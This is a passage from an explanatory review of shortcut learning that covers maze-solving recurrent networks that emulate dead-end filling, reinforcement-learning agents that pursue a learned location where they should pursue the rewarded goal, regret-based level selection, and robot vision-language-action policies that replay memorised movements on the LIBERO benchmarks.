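4. B still has A and E, E has B and F, and F has E and I. Nothing more can be filled.

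The remaining rooms, A, B, E, F and I, form the correct route. The method finds it without searching for a route or measuring its length. It works on every maze without loops because each room off the route is on a branch that ends in a dead end, and the method fills the branch from there back to the route.

Removing the wall between E and H leaves the shortest route as A, B, E, F, I. The method fills in C as before, but H now has two open neighbours, E and G, so it stays open. G and D also stay open, because G has D and H as neighbours and D has E and G. The method stops after one round and returns the correct route with a loop through D, G and H attached to it.

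Running the method for longer cannot remove the loop. Each room on a loop has at least two open neighbours, the rooms before and after it. The method cannot fill in a room until it has filled in one of these neighbours, and this is true of every room on the loop, so it can never fill in the first one. A corridor that joins a loop to the route also stays, because it is open at both ends. If the end of the maze lies on the loop (as it does when the wall between H and I is removed instead), both ways round remain in the answer, and the method cannot choose the shorter one.

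A recurrent convolutional network can plausibly learn this method because each step depends only on a room and its immediate neighbours, as in the colouring method for closed curves. Long branches take more rounds to fill, which is consistent with DT-Net needing more rounds on larger mazes.

### Mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues control the number of loops with a *percolation* parameter p, called the loop parameter below. The generator first makes a maze without loops, then removes each remaining wall between two rooms with probability p. Every removal creates a loop because the two rooms were already connected by another route. Any shortest route is then a correct answer.

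How many mazes this affects depends strongly on their size. In a maze of g × g rooms there are 2g(g − 1) places where two rooms meet. The loop-free maze has openings at g² − 1 of them, which leaves (g − 1)² walls. The probability that a maze has no loops is therefore

(1 − p)^((g − 1)²)

A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls and a 99×99 maze has 2,401. The share of mazes with at least one loop is as follows.

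| Loop parameter | 9×9 | 29×29 | 99×99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 18% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Dead-end filling gives a wrong answer on every maze with a loop, so its accuracy equals the share of mazes without loops. On 9×9 mazes, its accuracy would be 85 per cent with a loop parameter of 0.01 and about 19 per cent with 0.1.

DT-Net's accuracy also fell rapidly as the loop parameter rose above zero, and PI-Net's fell in nearly the same way. Extra rounds had helped on larger mazes but made no difference on mazes with loops, and DT-Net's output no longer changed after 30 rounds. One would expect this from a network that fills dead ends, since the filling stops when only the route and the loops remain. In the examples that Knutson and colleagues show, DT-Net's answers still contained the loops.

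### How closely DT-Net follows the algorithm

To check this, Knutson and colleagues wrote a program for dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and loop parameters. The outputs matched on 98.8 per cent of the mazes. A wrong answer from DT-Net counted as a match only if the algorithm gave the same wrong answer.

Agreement on loop-free mazes is weak evidence, because any correct method would give the same output there. Mazes with loops are more informative, because a network can get them wrong in a huge number of ways, and DT-Net nearly always made the same errors as dead-end filling. PI-Net's agreement was low, although many of its answers looked like dead-end filling's with pieces of corridor missing. Knutson and colleagues conclude that PI-Net approximates the same method less successfully.

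*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes earlier research, from February 2023 at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, that looked at the steps as well as the final answer. The author trained a network on 9×9 mazes with the method of Bansal and colleagues, gave it one 33×33 maze and plotted its output over 40 rounds. Dead ends turned dark first, and the dark colour spread back along each corridor to the next junction, where it stopped until all but one of the junction's branches had been decided. The author worked out the rule from this plot and only later found that it was a known algorithm. One maze is little evidence, but the observation and the later comparison of outputs support each other.

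DT-Net does not fully match dead-end filling, however. The algorithm solves every loop-free maze wherever the start is, but DT-Net failed on 28 per cent of small loop-free mazes when the start could be any room. The comparison that found 98.8 per cent agreement used only mazes whose start was a dead end, and the agreement would have been lower if it had included other starts. Knutson and colleagues therefore say that DT-Net "emulates" the algorithm and has learned it only approximately.

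Another mismatch appears in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who let networks of the same design work on one maze for 50 rounds and then replaced their internal values with those from a different maze. The networks recovered and solved the original maze. Dead-end filling as described above could not do this, because the replaced values would show some rooms on the correct route as already filled in, and the algorithm never reopens a room. The networks must have some way of correcting earlier decisions. So even near-perfect agreement between a network's final answers and the algorithm's leaves some doubt about how the network reaches them.

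Dead-end filling is a shortcut that relies on the maze having no loops. A method that searched for the shortest route would have scored the same in training, so the score alone does not explain why the network learned the shortcut. The FAR AI author suggests that training favors dead-end filling because it needs few rounds, and the training procedure rewards a usable answer after any number of rounds. Knutson and colleagues ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data, and they compare the failure to that of agents that seek a place in a maze. Neither suggestion has been tested directly.

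### Adding loops to the training mazes

If the networks fail because their training mazes had no loops, adding loops should help. To test this, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks from random weights on 9×9 mazes, using loop parameters of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. They reused DT-Net's design but had trouble adapting PI-Net's code for training, so they replaced PI-Net with a simpler equilibrium model, IT-Net. For comparison, they trained FF-Net, a feed-forward network with 30 layers and about 8.9 million weights, which cannot run for longer on a harder maze. They then measured each network's accuracy on 1,000 test mazes for each combination of maze size and loop parameter.

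Overall accuracy jumped when the training loop parameter rose from 0 to 0.01, particularly for DT-Net. Some improvement was bound to happen, because most of the test mazes contained loops and the new training mazes were more like them. Knutson and colleagues were surprised by how little it took. They speak of a tiny fraction of training mazes with loops, which is true at 0.001. At 0.01, however, the formula above gives loops in about 15 per cent of 9×9 mazes. Dead-end filling would get those mazes wrong, which gives a clear training signal against it. In the earlier example, where the flag is out of place on only one board in a thousand, the shortcut causes almost no training errors.

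Overall accuracy continued to rise with more loops in the training mazes, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. DT-Net trained on mazes without loops solved the larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Networks trained on mazes with loops did best on mazes similar to those in training and got worse as the mazes differed more. Knutson and colleagues could find no other pattern in which combinations of maze size and loop parameter the networks solved.

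It is unclear what the retrained networks had learned. *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes* (Knutson, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, says that the jump indicates a switch to a different underlying algorithm. The joint paper calls this only a possible interpretation. It reports that attempts to match the new networks' answers to an algorithm failed, and that these answers were less consistent in kind than the old ones. The caution seems justified, because a network that had switched to a correct general method should still have been able to solve larger mazes.

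One possible reason for the loss is that mazes with loops are harder to solve by local steps. Dead-end filling requires no measurement, but to choose between two ways round a loop, a network has to compare their lengths, which are small in a maze of 5×5 rooms. A network might learn to recognise the few sizes and shapes of loop that fit into such a maze, and this would not prepare it for a loop that winds through half of a 29×29 maze. Larger mazes also contain many more loops. With a loop parameter of 0.01, there is on average one loop in every six 9×9 mazes but about two in each 29×29 maze. Knutson and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

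DT-Net and IT-Net generalised about equally well despite their different designs and training procedures, and the paper concludes that the variety of the training mazes matters more than the choice of network. But among the networks that had seen no loops in training, IT-Net was the best at solving mazes with loops. In one example it drew a valid route of length 11 where the shortest had length 8, while DT-Net's answer to the same maze still contained loops. The reported computing time, about 180 hours at 10 hours per network, suggests one training run for each of the 18 combinations of design and loop parameter. Smaller differences between single runs could easily come from the random seed, but the large jump is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared in more than one design.

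### Should anyone have expected success on loops?

The test with loops was arguably unfair, and Knutson and colleagues call the network's failure on it perhaps unsurprising. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route, and the examples never showed that the answer should be the *shortest* one. "Mark everything that is not part of a dead end" describes the training answers just as well as "mark the shortest route".

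This objection is weaker than it seems, because DT-Net solved all 100 of the 99×99 mazes even though no network had seen a maze of that size in training. A feature's absence from training therefore doesn't determine whether a network can handle it. That depends on the rule the network has learned, and dead-end filling works on mazes of any size but fails on any maze with a loop.

Every answer in the training set is a single line from start to end. A network that had learned this would have drawn some route through a maze with loops, even if not always the shortest, as IT-Net did in the example above. DT-Net's answers to these mazes were not single lines from start to end.

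Anyone who accepts this objection also has to read the researchers' claims about these networks narrowly. Bansal and colleagues wrote that the learned algorithms in some cases "appear to be capable of solving problems of arbitrary size". If that covers only loop-free mazes that begin in a dead end, it agrees with the later tests up to 99×99. But the same article also describes the networks as learning scalable algorithms for solving whole classes of problems, and a reader could easily take the class to be mazes in general.

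Finally, it does not apply to the test with other starts. Those mazes come from the same procedure as the training mazes and have no loops, so there is only one route from start to end. Only the position of the start is new, and the training examples make clear what the answer should look like. Yet DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of these mazes at the size it was trained on. Knutson and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which changes to a test are reasonable is partly a philosophical question, but moving the start to another room is hard to call unreasonable. The smaller of the two failures is therefore the more informative one.

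## Game agents that learn a place instead of a goal

An agent that walks through a maze, unlike a network that only draws a route through it, can walk skilfully to the wrong place. The best-known examples come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues. Their agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network acts in a game, receives a reward for certain outcomes, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to reward.

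### The coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues adapted several games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games in which a program generates the levels. In one of them, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random reachable places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

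An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. The researchers therefore estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. The trained agents collected the coin more often than this estimate, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat even when it had never moved in training.

The second game is the maze with the cheese, in which the agent is a mouse. The agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers also trained a series of agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region at that corner, and most later work has studied the agent whose region was 5 by 5 cells.

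In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran that agent in 10,000 random mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so it did not simply ignore the cheese. In the rest it usually headed for the corner and occasionally stopped somewhere else. Its success rate over all mazes would be higher, because many of the excluded mazes had the cheese on the way to the corner.

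### Losing a skill or aiming it at the wrong target

If changing the contrast of its input images makes the CoinRun agent run into enemies, the agent has lost a skill. The slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* use changed contrast as their example of this kind of failure, a *capability generalisation failure*. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent still avoids enemies and crosses the level, but it pursues something other than what earned the reward. This can do more harm, because a skilled agent can reach bad outcomes that an incapable one would not.

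An agent with either problem can have a perfect training score, so training reward can't be used to predict the problems or tell them apart. A low test score doesn't distinguish them either, because a mouse stuck in a dead end and a mouse sitting in the wrong corner both earn nothing. For CoinRun, the researchers therefore counted two outcomes separately: how often the agent died or got stuck on levels with the coin in its usual place, and how often it reached the end without the coin on levels where the coin had been moved.

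They also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by heading for a particular cell or by reacting in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and less than 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths by hand to imitate the two failures, so the results check the definition more than they show how trained networks behave. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

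The CoinRun agent might have been heading right, or towards the tall end wall where the coin had always been. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and ran through it every time, so "move right" describes its behavior better.

The network contains a second part, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same levels, and a designer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

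Agents can also mistakenly learn to pursue things other than a place. In another version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In a game with keys and chests, only opening chests earned a reward, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

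### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues found evidence that the network still registers cheese outside the usual region, so a failure to register it probably doesn't explain the mouse's trips to the corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. About halfway through, it produces 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found eleven channels with high values at the position of the cheese, wherever it was in the maze.

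They then replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was not. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also carry its position.

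An informal student project looked for signs of the choice between cheese and corner later in the network, in the last convolutional layer. The project compared two mazes that differed in one wall, which determined whether the mouse had to go up or right to reach the cheese. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. In mazes with the cheese in the 5×5 region, if the channel's activations summed to more than 30, the path to the cheese almost certainly led up.

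The author then collected 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. Every maze measured 25 by 25 cells, with the mouse at the fork and the channel's total above 30. In the first group, the way to the cheese nearly always led up, and the mouse went up. In the second group, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time, but this usually took it towards the corner and away from the cheese. Channel 73 behaved in the same way for moves to the right. When its total was high and the cheese was in the region, the mouse moved right, towards the cheese, in 98 per cent of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still nearly always went right, but this took it towards the cheese in 33 per cent of cases and towards the corner in 65 per cent.

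It makes sense that the two channels match. The mouse starts at the bottom left and the cheese is at the top right during training, so reflecting a maze across the diagonal between these corners swaps "up" and "right" and produces another maze of the same kind.

To test whether the channel influences the mouse, an experiment set channel 121 to zero and ran the agent in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 cells, with the cheese in the bottom right corner so that going up was rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, compared with 40 per cent when the channel was intact. In 15.7 per cent of the mazes it succeeded only with the channel set to zero, and in 3.5 per cent only with the channel intact. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, and that this hurts its performance when the cheese is below it.

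The study covers one trained network, and the author selected channel 121 because it stood out in a single pair of mazes. Many other channels also take part in the decision. The comparison between the two groups of 1,000 somewhat overstates the difference, because the fork tends to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the region, and the author did not correct for this. Most importantly, we still don't know what makes the channel respond to the route to the corner. The author's self-described wild guess is that the network first learned to go to the corner, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and reached a perfect training score before it had lost the first habit.

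### Distance from the corner

The mouse's choice at the fork is partly predictable. A heat map that a member of the research team posted under the name monte m shows that the agent always found the cheese when it was inside the 5×5 region, and that its success depended, though not linearly, on the cheese's distance from the corner. Mini and colleagues predicted the outcome from the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, and from the distance between the fork and the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. Their predictions were right in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese".

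They also conclude that the straight-line distance from fork to cheese has its own effect, as if seeing the cheese nearby attracted the mouse. If so, it would be hard to describe the agent as weighing two fixed rewards and preferring the one it can get sooner, because only the number of steps affects how soon it arrives. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, two members of the team, are more cautious in a separate analysis on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The straight-line distance and the number of steps have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. They call their statistics non-rigorous and consider the evidence for an effect of straight-line distance weak. The evidence is stronger for the number of steps and the distance from cheese to corner,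 partly because editing mazes by hand to change these distances also changed what the mouse did.

Langosco and colleagues varied the side of the training region from 1 to 16 cells and found that as the region grew, agents more often reached cheese placed anywhere in the maze. To their surprise, the agents continued to use location as a cue until the region was quite large. In a discussion included in Grietzer and Turner's analysis, Turner reports that even the agent trained with a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner, although a region that size covers many of the smaller mazes entirely.

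In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment but trained the agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level. This modest change was enough for the agent to also collect coins placed elsewhere.

Geometry may explain the difference between the games. An agent that heads for the usual place, and takes the reward if it comes close to it, would score perfectly in training whenever the region is small. It would also do well on the CoinRun test, because an agent running from left to right passes near the coin wherever it is. In a maze, however, the path to the corner may never pass near the cheese. Distance influences the mouse's choice, which fits this explanation, but none of these experiments tested it.

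A reader in the same discussion suggested scattering the 25 permitted cheese positions over the whole maze instead of confining them to the 5×5 region. This would show whether the agent needs more positions or only more widely spread ones. Turner thought there was a good chance that training this way would produce an agent closer to a pure cheese-seeker.

### More levels of the same kind

Game researchers already knew of a simpler problem, in which an agent trained on too few levels can memorise sequences of moves that work on those levels and fail on new ones. Karl Cobbe and colleagues designed the Procgen suite in 2019 to address this problem. It lets researchers generate many different levels and test agents on new levels from the same generator. Training on more levels makes memorising harder and general skill at the game more useful.

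Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 levels, and the agents learned the skill. But every CoinRun training level had the coin at the right-hand end, so adding more such levels would not have helped. The researchers list a varied training environment among the conditions for goal misgeneralisation, because without it an agent has no robust skill to use for the wrong purpose.

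Agents went after the coin far more reliably when the researchers varied its position in training, so that it was not always at the end of the level. Placing it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to produce this improvement, and doing so in more levels helped further.

### Choosing levels by regret

In practice, the designer may not know which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that searches for the informative levels automatically. It relies on *regret*, the gap between the best score anyone could get on a level and the score the agent gets. Write V(π, θ) for the average score of policy π on level θ. The regret is then

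G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. As with the flag boards, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses very little on average if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. On a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however, its regret can be close to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an *adversary*, a second procedure that picks the training levels, looks for high regret, it will pick mazes like this one until the mouse goes to the cheese.

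The ideal version of the method finds the policy with the smallest regret on its worst level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum also scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. This holds because a policy that sees the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of it therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so on any average of levels.

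The adversary has to maximise regret, not just seek low scores. Every policy scores zero in a maze with no way to the cheese, so an adversary that sought low scores would keep choosing such mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Regret on these mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret avoids them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions in three games: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a game with keys and chests. They varied the share of levels that separate the intended goal from the shortcut between 0.001 and 10 per cent, and included 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the fixed mixture, needed about 10 per cent of such levels in the corner maze and the keys game, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze. The 2 per cent that was enough for the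 coin therefore doesn't apply to every game.

Two methods chose levels by regret. *Prioritised level replay* stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. With the cheese in the corner, every version of both methods worked with a share of 1 per cent, a tenth of what ordinary training required, and some worked with less. To see where agents still failed, the researchers placed the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze with fixed walls. Agents trained with the more advanced methods went to the cheese in more of the positions, though this result comes from one training run per setting.

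The best results depended on information that is usually unavailable. Computing regret requires the best possible score on each level, which a program calculated exactly in one set of experiments by solving the level. With these exact values, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The other set used the agent's highest score so far on the level as an estimate, and ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Chests are scarce in that game's informative levels, so the agent rarely gets a high score there by luck. Its highest score stays low, which makes the estimated regret too small, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent needs.

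The methods also cannot use levels that never come up in training. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into an informative one, so it had no informative levels to train on when their initial share was zero. With edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even when that share was zero. This requires a simulator that can produce the unusual levels and a reward that is still correct in them. Where neither training nor editing can reach such levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to having the agent detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

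## Robot policies that remember where objects stood

Unlike the mouse that went to the corner, which learned from rewards, most robot policies learn by copying people. They can still fail in a similar way, moving the arm smoothly to where an object stood in training even though the object is now somewhere else.

### Copying a person's movements

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model already trained on images and text. Researchers then train it further on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a robot doing a task under a person's control. The model learns to predict the arm's next movement in the recording from the camera images, the written instruction and the arm's current state. This method is called *behaviour cloning*.

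Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, describe the usual form of the prediction. The network outputs a *chunk*, a short series of movements. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three shift the gripper, three turn it, and one opens or closes it. Some networks predict these numbers directly. Others, including π0 and its successor π0.5, use *flow matching*. In this method, training mixes the correct chunk a with random noise x₀,

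x_τ = (1 − τ) x₀ + τ a

where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network sees the mixture and learns to predict the *velocity* a − x₀, which points from the noise to the correct chunk. When it controls a robot, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted velocity in small steps until it has a chunk to carry out.

In both cases, the training error depends only on how closely the predicted movements match the recorded ones. If a bottle stood in the same place in every recording, a network that always moves the gripper to that place matches the recordings as well as one that locates the bottle.

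### Fifty demonstrations of nearly one layout

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Most studies use four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks. The paper's title presents it as a test of how robots transfer knowledge from one task to another, but it is now the standard test for vision-language-action models. Recent models succeed in well over 90 per cent of attempts.

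LIBERO provides 50 human demonstrations of each task. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that these 50 show almost the same layout. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a task by its instruction, surroundings, objects, starting arrangement and success condition. In a LIBERO test, only the starting arrangement differs from training, by shifts too small to notice by eye. A score above 90 per cent is therefore in-distribution accuracy on a very narrow distribution. A policy could earn it by recognising the task and repeating the movement that belongs to it.

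### What happened when the objects moved

To find out whether policies were doing this, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, which makes larger changes to the same tasks. It can change the objects' colour, texture or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings, or the task itself. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the four suites using the leaderboard figures that Singh and Kanjilal reproduce.

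| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the objects | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Positions of the objects | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OpenVLA and π0 failed every position test in all four suites. π0.5 succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts in Goal, 20 per cent in Spatial, 17 per cent in Object and 8 per cent in LIBERO-10. A model that repeats a learned movement can still succeed in the tests in the top two rows, because the layout and the task stay the same, so the high scores there are not evidence against replay. For the same reason, a model's average over all five kinds of change is a poor measure of how it handles moved objects.

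In the position test, objects trade places. The salad dressing, for example, might be swapped with another item. An arm that returns to where the salad dressing used to be therefore finds the wrong object there.

The scores in the bottom row are less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual test programs take the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. The policy would then receive the old instruction while the program checked for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which leaderboard entries this affected. π0.5 scored 4 per cent with the old instruction and 26 per cent with the correct one in an independent re-run reported in an online discussion of the benchmark's code. The position test doesn't have this problem because its instruction never changes.

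### Reaching for a bottle that is not there

Zhou and colleagues also removed the salad dressing from the scene. The arm still moved to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. In the original scene, they replaced the instruction with a string of letters such as "xxx", and the arm made almost the same movement as before and grasped the salad dressing.

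These cases have no right answer, so they show which cues the policy relies on, not how well it performs a task. Standing still might be sensible, but none of the demonstrations showed it. Zhou and colleagues also report individual examples, not rates. Still, an arm that closes on air cannot have been using the sight of the bottle to guide it, and an arm that carries out the usual task under a meaningless instruction must have taken the task from the scene.

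### How far an object can move

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorise action sequences. A policy that only replayed memorised actions would fail as soon as the object left the gripper's path. To test this, they moved the target object by increasing distances. Success rates fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5.

The article does not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the released files that 0.1 corresponds to 7 centimetres. The two limits are therefore about 14 and 28 centimetres. They also reran π0.5 on the Object suite, with 200 attempts at each distance in each of two directions across the table. It succeeded in just over 90 per cent of attempts at 7 centimetres, about 60 per cent at 14, about 10 per cent or less at 28, and none at 35.

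At the largest distance, half of the attempts were impossible for any policy. In one direction, the object was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other, the basket was positioned off the table in four tasks, and the file for a fifth would not load. π0.5 also failed every attempt that was possible, so the impossible ones did not change its score at this distance, but they would lower the score of a stronger policy.

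The gradual decline means that π0.5 adjusts its movement to what it sees, at least when the object is close to its old place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same in some weaker models. They moved three objects from the Goal suite to new positions, left the old places empty and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the object had moved by less than 20 centimetres, the gripper closed on it in 42.5 per cent of attempts with π0 and 80 per cent with π0-FAST, a variant of π0. Beyond 30 centimetres, the figures were 0 and 3 per cent. With OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, the figure was only 5 per cent even at the short distances, so "replay" describes that model better than it describes π0 or π0-FAST.

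Zhang and colleagues suggest that distance matters because the part of π0.5 that produces movements attends less to the requested object when the gripper is farther from it, especially in the wrist camera's image. Such a policy can correct a grasp near the end of a movement, but by then it may have moved the arm toward a remembered location, too far from the object to detect it.

### A milder test of layout

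Distance may also explain why scores are much higher on another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including the layout of the objects. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 scores 96.9 per cent on the original tasks and 86.0 per cent on changed layouts. The contrast between the benchmarks is sharper for OpenVLA-OFT, which scores 88.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus layouts and zero on LIBERO-PRO's exchanged positions in the comparison by Dalal and colleagues.

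When Zhang and colleagues ran six models on the LIBERO-Plus layouts, the gripper first closed on the right object in 88 to 95 per cent of attempts. Some of these models almost never reached an exchanged object in LIBERO-PRO's Object suite, so most of the LIBERO-Plus layouts probably leave the target at or near its old place. A good score on them shows that a policy tolerates a rearranged scene, but doesn't show whether it can find an object that has moved across the table.

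The exact figures are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured 72.6 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, 16 points below the score in Dalal and colleagues' table, and neither article explains the difference. LIBERO-PRO's zeros are not quite exact either, since π0 succeeded in 14 per cent of the position tests in Goal and 8.4 per cent in Spatial in Zhang and colleagues' runs.

### Familiar rooms, new requests and new starting points

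Researchers can also test whether a policy follows the scene by changing the request and keeping the layout fixed. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated household robot. Its instructions single out one of several similar objects by position or size, as in "Reach the largest plate from the countertop". The policy had the design of π0.5 but used a different vision-language model.

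Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as a *soft success* if the robot completed the task or at least made visible progress towards the right target. For reaching tasks, this meant that it touched no wrong object and came closer to the right one than to any other. With new scenes and new instructions, the policy achieved soft success in 41.6 per cent of attempts. In scenes from its training, but with a request for a different object, the rate was only 16.1 per cent, and in 70.0 per cent of attempts the robot committed to an object or place that the instruction had not named. The familiar scene led it towards the target it had learned there. In a task with two storage boxes, for example, it went to the right box in only 4 per cent of attempts with a changed request, far less often than by chance.

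Marking the right target with a red dot in the camera image raised soft success to 60.3 per cent in new scenes and 38.0 per cent in familiar ones. The dots' positions came from the simulator, so they were accurate, but the robot still committed to a wrong target in 43.9 per cent of attempts in familiar scenes.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the demonstrations for a task in which the robot reaches for one of two paperback books. In the original recordings, the requested book was associated with a fixed side. The team added movement to the beginning of each recording so that the robot started midway between the books. In 69 attempts with a changed request, wrong choices fell from 79.7 to 43.5 per cent, but completed tasks stayed at 10.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues note that the longer recordings also gave the network more movement to learn from, so the weaker association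 with one side may not explain the whole improvement.

They also trained a policy to drive the robot to places such as the fridge or the garage. It receives the current camera image and a series of pictures from an earlier tour of the building. It arrived in 59.9 per cent of attempts across ten destinations. In a small separate test in a two-floor house, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts from starting points in the region covered by training, and in 0 of 20 from new positions in the kitchen. The furniture stayed in place and only the robot's starting point changed, much as in the mazes where DT-Net failed once the start could be any room.

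A difference of 19 successes is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The policy might misread the tour pictures from a new viewpoint, have learned only certain routes, or be unable to make the movements the new route requires. Chen and colleagues say the test does not separate these explanations. In other attempts they saw the robot collide with furniture and get stuck in doorways, so some failures may have little to do with memory. The policy also did rather badly at three destinations that required it to travel against the order of the tour pictures. This is consistent with the policy having learned a direction of travel, but those routes differ in other ways too.

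### Following the scene or following the name

In the LIBERO-PRO position test, a robot arm that reaches for an object's old place could have learned either of two shortcuts. It might recognise the scene and repeat the movement it learned there, or it might have learned to link a word in the instruction, such as "butter", with a certain spot on the table. Both shortcuts lead to the same place, because the scene's usual task took place where the requested object used to stand.

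Zhang and colleagues tested whether six models were relying on the scene or on the object's name to decide where to move a robot arm. They kept a scene unchanged but requested another object in it, one that had stood in a different place in its own training scene. A model that relies on the scene moves the arm to the old task's target. A model that relies on the name moves it to where the requested object stood in its own training scene, and a model that locates the object visually moves it to the object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA relied on the scene, while π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 relied on the name.

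π0.5 was a special case. In the position test, on five tasks from the Object suite, the other five models almost always closed the gripper at the old place, but π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at its attention from words to patches of the image. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention that the words "wine bottle" gave to the bottle's new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent. The original vision-language model behind all three π models shows a similar shift. π0 and π0-FAST do not, and they had already lost it in their general robot training, before they saw any LIBERO task.

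High attention to an object does not show that the object affects the movement, so Zhang and colleagues also cut connections inside the network. The instruction can influence the movement by two routes. On the *grounding pathway*, information passes from the words to the image patches and then to the movement part. On the *direct pathway*, it passes from the words straight to the movement part. For this test, they left out cases where the moved object stood where another object had stood in training, which reduced the count for the intact network from 42 to 29.

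| Connections in π0.5 | Moved object reached, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Intact | 29 |
| Grounding pathway cut | 0 |
| Direct pathway cut | 64 |

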